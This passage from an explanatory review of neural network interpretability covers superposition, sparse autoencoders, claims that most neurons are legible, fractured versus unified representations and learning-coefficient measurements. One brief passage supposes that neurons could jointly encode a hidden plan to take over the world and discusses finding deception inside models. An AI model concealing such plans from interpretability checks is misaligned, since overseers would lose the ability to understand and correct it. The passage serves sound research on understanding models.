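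The helix was a useful target for training, so the geometric account captured something relevant to the task. But most of the improvement came from changes outside the helix. "A perfect helix plus noise" is therefore an incomplete explanation of this model, just as "exact subtraction plus noise" is of Claude. One possible reason is that the original model made its largest errors when it had seen only one to three earlier lines. It may not yet have had a good estimate of the line width, and counting the characters in the current line more accurately would not have provided one.

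## Single neurons in image and language models

One curve could replace the ten features that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts because the counts come in order. Most of what a language model learns has no such order. No curve or formula connects the Titanic, the state of Colorado and the phrase "do it yourself", but a model has to respond sensibly to all of them. So the best explanation of a large network may be a very long list of parts that are easy to understand individually. For years, many researchers thought that a network's own neurons could not be the parts on that list.

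### A neuron for cats and cars

The doubts go back to InceptionV1, an image recognition network from Google (2014). Olah and colleagues traced circuits among its neurons, but they also described neuron 4e:55, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several inputs that look unrelated. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret when he and Olah first studied them.

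A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be responding to a property they share, such as sleekness. The forum explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* suggests a test: if the property were sleekness, a search for images that excite the neuron should also turn up snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers had run tests like this on similar neurons and found only cats and cars.

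Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, by its most generous measure.

### Five features in two dimensions

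The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping features that rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that hold five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart". A regular pentagon makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Space the five features evenly around a circle, so that each one is a pair of activations:

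dog (1, 0), apple (0.31, 0.95), heart (−0.81, 0.59), boat (−0.81, −0.59), king (0.31, −0.95).

Either unit alone is polysemantic, since the first has a positive activation for dog, apple and king. A later layer can still tell the features apart. To look for apple, it computes

reading(apple) = max(0, 0.31 · h₁ + 0.95 · h₂ − 0.31),

where h₁ and h₂ are the two activations. The weighted sum is 1 for apple, 0.31 for its neighbours dog and heart, and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and cutting off negative results leaves only apple. The other four readings work the same way. If two features are present, their activations add up:

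| Features present | dog | apple | heart | boat | king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and apple | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and heart | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When dog and heart occur together, they produce a false apple and hide both of the real features. Five of the ten possible pairs cause this kind of error. But if each feature independently occurs in one input out of a hundred, two or more occur together in only about one input out of a thousand. The errors then do little harm, and the network can represent three extra features.

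Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces this distinction to a glossary by Neel Nanda. Suppose two units represent only two features, at 45 and 135 degrees to the first unit's axis. Both units would respond to both features, even though there would be no more features than units and rotating the axes would separate the features completely. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only weak evidence of superposition.

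### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

If features overlap, researchers need a way to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in activation space, and each f is that direction's strength, which can't be negative. In the basic version, training minimises

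(squared error of the sum) + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …),

where λ sets how heavily the strengths count. This penalty matters because different sums can give the same point. On the pentagon, the point for heart is 1 times heart, but it is also 1.62 times apple plus 1.62 times boat. The strengths add up to 1 in one case and 3.24 in the other, so training prefers the single entry.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the set known from single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

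But the reconstructions leave out information that the model uses. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-4, when run on reconstructed activations, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

A reconstruction can score well and still have a deficit of that kind. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers set one layer's activations to zero, and is 2.1 when they use the reconstruction instead. The reconstruction has recovered 99 per cent of the loss. However, loss falls very slowly as training computation grows. If loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, the 5 per cent increase from 2.0 to 2.1 corresponds to training the model with 38 per cent of the computation. Bushnaq made a similar argument on a forum, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. One commenter agreed, but pointed out that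 the right scaling curve is hard to find, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

Hopes for the method had faded by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Using features for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

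In a control experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Common quality scores, including automatic ratings of how interpretable the features are, were nearly the same as for autoencoders trained on trained models. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a single word and is easy to label. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned.

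### The V shape

Cammarata had helped to popularise the cat-and-car neuron, but in his essay of 15 October 2026 he retracted the conclusion he had drawn from it. *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying that he had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might show. He decided that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* mentions fox faces and V-shaped flames. Earlier tests had supposedly looked for unexpected examples like these and found none.

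The V shape leaves some of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. The 2020 description also included cat legs, which aren't obviously V-shaped. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V is what they have in common. This is a more modest claim than his original, "it's not a cat and car neuron". A pure V detector would respond equally to a V on any object. If this neuron responds more strongly to a V on a cat or a car, its description has to include the V, cats and cars.

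Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation: a neuron starts with one function and adds related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Inputs that share a neuron under superposition need have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, but if recursive generalisation is the explanation, a chain of related steps should connect them. Researchers can look for that chain in versions of the network saved earlier in training.

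Cammarata also withdraws the main example of superposition in a circuit. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they thought that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination. He now says that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature this way.

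He thinks the last layer was illegible because the architecture made learning difficult there. He retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, using newer techniques that help deep layers learn, and he judges 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons covered specific cars. If lack of room caused superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things. These results are good evidence against superposition in these image networks, if other people agree with his judgement of what is legible.

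The same conclusion may not hold for every network. In the network trained on random walks through Manhattan, the directions for different intersections overlapped. But that overlap was in the activations passed between blocks, so each MLP neuron could still have a single function.

### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

Cammarata's most widely repeated figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. News reports compare the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, but *I Can See Everything* points out that the two figures are not comparable.

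One difference is the unit being counted. Neurons in recent language models multiply two weighted sums, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a pole. The two poles affect later layers in opposite directions, so a neuron with one main role per pole can have two roles. If 90 per cent of poles had a single role and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have a single role at each pole. GPT-2 XL's activations barely go below zero, so the 2023 project in effect counted one pole per neuron.

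The criterion also changed. The 2023 project scored written explanations by how well they predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new audit estimates how many functions a pole has. The Hindustan Times article gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same model. With current AI tools, Cammarata finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, with a sampling error of about four percentage points. Since the network's weights are unchanged, the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different standard, though the figures don't show how much each contributed.

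The percentage also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats his figures as a rough guide. In small samples where he considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

According to IBTimes UK, Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection has merit because almost any set of inputs has something in common if the description can be vague enough. Cammarata replies that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with grouped meanings, since the network processes those meanings similarly.

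His examples vary in how easy they are to check. In one large language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to scrambled strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. The strings were words containing "pr" encoded in Base64, which turns "pro" into "cHJv". That explanation is specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. He also describes a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works out better than the expensive alternative, but a reader could stretch that description to fit many texts. Researchers can tell a good description from a flexible one by using it to predict activations that its author has not seen.

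### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion that Goodfire released on 10 November. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains many small blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

One experiment tested how many activations matter by keeping only the strongest 7.8 per cent in the chosen experts on every token and setting the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. That increase is small given how much was removed, but not negligible. On the illustrative scaling curve used above for sparse autoencoders, the higher loss corresponds to training with 56 per cent of the computation.

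They next asked what a neuron does when it is strongly active. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected, and called the result a subcircuit. They then grouped a neuron's subcircuits into modes, according to the role the neuron plays in them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

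Grouping by role can give a different count from grouping by topic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the texts that activate a neuron by meaning and describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models. Such a neuron can still have a single role if it has the same effect on later layers for each kind of text.

A grouping procedure always returns groups, so finding a few tidy modes is weak evidence without a control. Tigges and colleagues include baselines that replace neurons with random directions, which mix many neurons and should have no role of their own. If random directions produced equally tidy modes, the tidiness would come from the method, as it did with sparse autoencoders on random networks. Tigges and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that neurons are the "atomic units" of the computation, though they accept that some are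 genuinely polysemantic.

The prediction tests most directly address Nanda's complaint about loose criteria. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and the model misclassifies 5 per cent of both active and inactive passages, then out of 100,000 passages it would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out almost 5,000.

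In a harder test, the model used the description to guess the neuron's activation at every token in text where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these guesses in place of the removed neuron's activations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions have reach, because a description that only summarised known examples would give little help in writing stronger ones.

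All these results hold best for strong activations. Neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are in their highest or lowest 3 per cent, and descriptions are also most precise there. The companion paper thus supports the claim that short descriptions cover most of what matters about most neurons but become less reliable as activations get weaker. This is narrower than the claim in the essay's title.

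### What neurons write

A neuron's effect on later layers depends on its output weights, so the texts that excite it don't determine what it does. Cammarata's Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. An Anthropic Fellows study of 23 November 2026 examines what neurons output rather than what excites them.

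Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, had already followed neurons' effects through whole circuits in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with a neuron's activation, to estimate every neuron's influence at once instead of patching neurons one by one. Their circuits needed about as few neurons as circuits built from sparse autoencoders need features.

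*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are here". In questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded separate steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

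This weakens the practical case for sparse autoencoders. Researchers had accepted the reconstruction error because they expected the model's own neurons to give larger and messier circuits. If neurons give circuits of similar size, there is less reason to accept that error, since using neurons directly avoids it. But Gorton's curve detectors are a reason to keep the method, because nobody had noticed these features by looking at neurons one at a time.

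### A longer list in larger models

A hundred neurons can control one grammatical choice, but a model processing ordinary text has to do many things at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a preliminary study by a little-known group, tested how many neurons this takes in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, it found the number of neurons the model had to keep at every token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent, the same rise as in Goodfire's experiment.

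In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The other families showed the same pattern:

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
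| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The increases differ partly because the families cover different ranges of model size. The largest Gemma 3 model is 100 times the size of the smallest, while the larger Granite model is four times the size of the smaller. The test may also be slightly stricter for large models, because they usually start with a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9 per cent is a smaller absolute increase.

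The group also questions how sparse Goodfire's model is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them.

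Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, all the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

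None of this refutes Cammarata, who expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. The group has not yet run its planned study of his 90 per cent estimate. But its results show that the list of parts could be very long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, so describing each one in 15 words would take about 4.3 million words.

### Legible parts and an understood whole

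A list of that length fails the condition of brevity even if every entry is correct. It may also leave out how the entries combine. Alice and Bob disagreed about the XOR network's algorithm even though its three neurons had obvious meanings. In Llama 3.1 8B, we can describe what each neuron with a period of 10 does, but the circle that carries the last digit appears only when we consider several of them together. Goodfire's researchers work on both kinds of description. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved structure in networks "abundant and undeniable".

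According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the article's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A description of either neuron alone would not reveal what the two do in combination.

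The published measurements can't rule this out. The 73 per cent figure in the simulation test applies to repairing the damage from one neuron while the rest of the network runs normally. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, their errors might accumulate or cancel, so the figure doesn't measure how faithful the whole list is. And an average rise in loss of 2.9 per cent over ordinary text could hide a much larger change on rare inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

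Cammarata answers that understanding part of a network makes the rest easier to understand, just as each solved entry in a crossword limits what its neighbours can be. He thinks it may be easier to understand the whole network than to pick out a single concept such as deception from a mass of unidentified neurons. He expects deception to consist of smaller components that researchers will discover only by looking. The plan is reasonable, but he calls the idea that it might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

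### The pragmatic and ambitious positions

How complete an explanation needs to be depends on what interpretability is for. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a "pragmatic vision" for the field. They had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems, where they could measure progress using tasks with checkable results. They recommend trying simple methods such as probes first, and complicated ones only if those fail. On this view, a partial account of a model is worth having if it helps with the task and other safety methods cover some of what it misses.

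In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who had measured the losses of sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, defends the goal of fully understanding models through simple, faithful circuits. The main argument for this goal is that a method which passes today's tests may fail on a new model for reasons that nobody can diagnose without knowing how the model works. The argument against it is that full understanding may arrive too late or never, and it is hard to tell whether a project with such a distant goal is making progress.

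The disappointing results of sparse autoencoders gave the pragmatic side much of its evidence. The neuron studies suggest that the ambitious project would take less work, since researchers can study the model without first training a second network. But they have not settled the dispute. Nanda said that Cammarata's essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and a comment in *I Can See Everything* lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought it was merely fine. Hundreds of thousands of legible neurons are still far from the simple circuits that Gao wants, which is one reason some researchers train networks to be sparse from the start. For the pragmatic side, a map of neurons would be worth making if it led researchers to a fault that probes and ordinary testing had missed.

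## Two networks that draw the same picture

Even if every neuron in a network has a clear function, the network as a whole may be badly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture but work very differently inside. In the main example, both networks draw a skull. One evolved on a website where people bred pictures, and the other learned to copy that skull by gradient descent, the usual method of reducing the error in many small steps.

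### A bred skull and a trained skull

Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Plotting one hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, so researchers can see the skull take shape layer by layer.

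The website, Picbreeder, showed each user 15 pictures. The user picked favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next 15 by randomly altering and combining the networks that drew the favourites. NEAT could add neurons and connections as well as change weights. Nobody set a target, and users could continue from pictures that others had published. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical, and then face-like, long before one of them looked like a skull.

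Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colours. The two pictures look identical, but the hidden neurons differ greatly. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons represent the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers contain a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

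Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, a test they call a weight sweep. In the evolved network, sweeping one weight opened the jaw smoothly, and sweeping another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distorted the whole picture and usually broke its symmetry. The researchers chose the published examples to show each network at its best, but they released every sweep, so readers can check the selection.

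### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what should be a single regularity, such as the similarity between the skull's two sides. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. In another trained network, which draws an apple, sweeps that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The evolved networks come close to the opposite, a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

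A simpler picture helps to separate the two faults. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the V-shaped graph of y = |x|. Three invented networks can draw it perfectly for x between −1 and 1, each with a weight k equal to 1. ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. The table shows their heights after k rises to 1.2:

| Network | x = −1 | x = −0.5 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
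|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, with k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| ReLU(−x) + k · ReLU(x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 − k · ReLU(x + 1) + 2 · ReLU(x) | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first network is unified, so both arms of the V get steeper together. The second is fractured because each arm has its own weight. The third is also entangled because the same change makes the left arm steeper and the right arm flatter. It fails outside the range it was built for, giving 1 instead of 2 at x = −2.

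Lehman and Stanley, who co-wrote the skull study, tested whether this organisation affects later learning. They trained networks on only the right half of the V, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one, and repeated this many times. The left half deteriorated much less in networks built by hand to be unified than in networks trained from scratch. A similar test on pictures gave the same result.

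The third formula shows how training on one half can damage the other. Raising all three coefficients by 0.2 leaves the right arm perfect but makes the left arm steeper, and the error doesn't show up in data from the right half. But the second network would pass the test, because its left arm has a weight that training on the right never changes. The experiment therefore measures the harm from entanglement better than the harm from fracture. Lehman and Stanley also mostly asked for changes that suited the unified networks. When the new slope was too far from the old one, even those networks lost their symmetry.

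### What the skull can't settle

The trained skull network might be well organised in some other set of coordinates, since a meaningful feature doesn't have to line up with a single neuron. Kumar and colleagues re-plotted the activations along their main directions of variation and found slightly more order. They also swept weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any choice of coordinates. The evolved network's image still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's image still became distorted. A network with only ReLU neurons was just as disorganised, so the unusual mixture of sine, bell-shaped and other neurons didn't cause the disorder.

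Architecture matters more. When Kumar and colleagues trained the evolved network's original, irregular layout from random weights, all three attempts failed to reproduce the skull. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, had more success with the layered version, keeping the weights that encode the evolved wiring and randomising the rest. Gradient descent then found partly organised features, many of them symmetrical. They also started from a fully connected network, repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained what was left. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer. Removing the same number of weights by other methods didn't make the features clearer, so it matters which connections remain.

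Do and colleagues scored a network by the share of its weights that they could change while an AI model still recognised the picture. This is a weaker test than requiring the change to do something meaningful, such as open a jaw, because a weight with almost no effect would pass. But their results suggest that gradient descent doesn't always produce a fractured solution, even for these pictures.

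The comparison also changes several things at once. The evolved skull is a rare success among many shapeless pictures, and people selected its ancestors partly for having interesting offspring, so it is less surprising that small changes to its weights look meaningful to people. The other network was trained on one finished skull, and nothing in its task suggested that a jaw could open. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that suggests the difference comes from the fixed target rather than from gradient descent. When NEAT was used to reproduce Picbreeder images without human guidance, its networks were much larger than the originals, a possible sign of fracture.

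The largest gap is between a network that draws one picture and a language model. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as evidence that GPT-3 uses separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has unified the procedures or that it has more of them. They also cite the local rules found in Othello-GPT and the arithmetic heuristics found in language models.

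Later work on arithmetic weakens that part of their case, because Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism for small sums involving months, weekdays or plain numbers. Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis, and they suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether more data would unify it. The skull pair establishes the narrower claim that identical outputs on every possible input don't determine how a network is organised.

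### Explanation by causes

If the way a network learns a solution shapes how that solution is organised, the learning process may be the best explanation. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights, and they consider the code much easier to understand. On their view, the compact description consists of the architecture, the objective (what training tries to minimise), the learning rule and the data. They conjecture that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists should concentrate on learning and development.

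Researchers can use such an account to predict what happens when they change one of the causes. A network that adds modulo 59 learns the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock when its attention strengths are constant. A network trained on random walks through Manhattan learns a better map than one trained on shortest routes. Such accounts successfully explain why a solution has a certain form, which a list of neurons would not do.

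A hundred lines of training code leave out what the finished network does with a particular input. The only general way to find that out from the code is to run the training, which produces the same unexplained weights. The code also doesn't determine a single solution. Networks trained in the same way to combine permutations ended up with different solutions because their random starting values differed. The two skull networks share an architecture and an output, so a historical account has to include the order in which features appeared. For a language model, the description must also include the training data, which is usually far longer than the weights, so the full description isn't short.

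Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein make a stronger claim in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). They argue that networks with very many weights, trained on very many examples, fit the data directly instead of learning simple rules that people could read. These networks handle new inputs by interpolation, which means estimating from the examples around them. If the examples cover the world densely enough, almost every new input lies between familiar ones, so a network doesn't need the underlying rule. Hasson and colleagues compare this with evolution, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without understanding them.

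Direct fit predicts good performance where examples are dense and unreliable performance beyond them. The third V-shaped formula fits this prediction, since it is perfect between −1 and 1 but wrong at −2. So do the Manhattan networks trained on shortest routes, which performed badly with detours.

Other cases fit less well. Othello-GPT correctly predicted the legal moves for edited boards that no legal game can reach. In modular addition, the inputs are arbitrary labels, so no number starts out as a neighbour of any other. The network had to arrange the numbers on circles before it could interpolate between them, and that arrangement already contains the rule for adding. A network can therefore learn a simple rule even if dense data remove the need for one.

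### Measuring when a solution changes

A historical explanation has to identify when the solution changed, and accuracy can stay flat while an algorithm forms, as it did before grokking. Singular learning theory offers a structural measure. This branch of statistics studies models in which many different weight settings give the same output. Its local learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast the room around a solution shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε, then for small ε, ignoring a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

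V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant.

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², those settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. In these examples, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. A low λ means a solution is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

If only the coefficients in the three V-shaped formulas can change, λ is 1/2 for the unified network, 1 for the fractured one and 3/2 for the entangled one. But adding an adjustable constant to the fractured network would raise its λ to 3/2 as well, without entangling anything. λ measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, not whether the network's parts have sensible roles.

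Nobody can calculate such a volume directly for millions of weights. Edmund Lau and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by sampling. From the trained weights, they take many small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, while a penalty keeps the weights close to the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss during the steps − loss at the start),

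where n is the number of training examples. If many directions are free, the noise does little damage and the estimate is low. The result depends on the step size and the strength of the penalty, so changes during training are easier to trust than single values.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate in a small language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. They marked a new stage wherever the estimate levelled off, then examined the model on either side of each boundary. By about step 900, the model had learned which tokens often follow which, and by about step 6,500 it had learned common longer phrases. Heads that attend to the previous token formed by about step 8,500. By about step 17,000, the model had induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding the current token's previous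 appearance and copying what came next.

The coefficient rose in most stages but fell slightly while the previous-token heads were forming, even though the loss kept falling. This is good evidence that the coefficient detects changes in the solution that the loss alone doesn't reveal. Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests of attention and behaviour to identify the heads, so the coefficient is most useful for deciding where in training to look.

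### Training for sparse connections

Researchers can also train networks in ways that make a legible solution more likely. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so its effects are easier to trace.

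One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit Gao and colleagues found, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, but not when they removed the circuit and kept the rest. Across their tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss.

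A circuit that people can understand can still make mistakes. Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a nested list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and tests confirmed this. Someone who assumed that the model used the ideal algorithm, which counts the brackets, would not have predicted these errors.

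Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits explain the sparse models, not the ordinary ones people use, although Gao and colleagues describe early attempts to link the two.

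Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restrict activations instead of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP block but allows only the eight strongest to be active for any token. Another model wrote descriptions of the neurons and used these descriptions to pick out passages that activated them, with 87 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 61 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50. An ordinary model with equally wide blocks reached only 67 per cent, so most of the improvement came from sparsity.

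The sparse model needed blocks eight times as wide to match the ordinary model's loss. Korznikov and colleagues found that a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. That is far fewer than large models need, but the stories use simple language, so the model may have had much less to learn.

### Staying close to a known algorithm

Sparse training makes a solution easier to read but doesn't determine the algorithm. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) choose the algorithm in advance in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. Before training, their texture classifier computes exactly the scattering transform, an established method of image analysis. The transform passes an image through wavelets, which are small wave patterns of various sizes and orientations. It records the strength of each response, passes the results through more wavelets and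 averages over areas of the image. The resulting numbers describe the texture, and a final layer learns to assign them to classes.

Ordinary training could move the weights until they no longer had any clear relation to this method. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows with the distance between the current weights and the original ones. They also prove that, under certain stability conditions, a limit on this distance limits how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The table gives accuracy on new images, in per cent, after training on all the available data:

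| Dataset | Fixed algorithm | Adjusted, strong penalty | Adjusted, no penalty | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuroTex | 94.6 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| EuroSAT | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| DTD | 35.4 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 34.1 |
| MINC-2500 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 57.2 | 55.4 |

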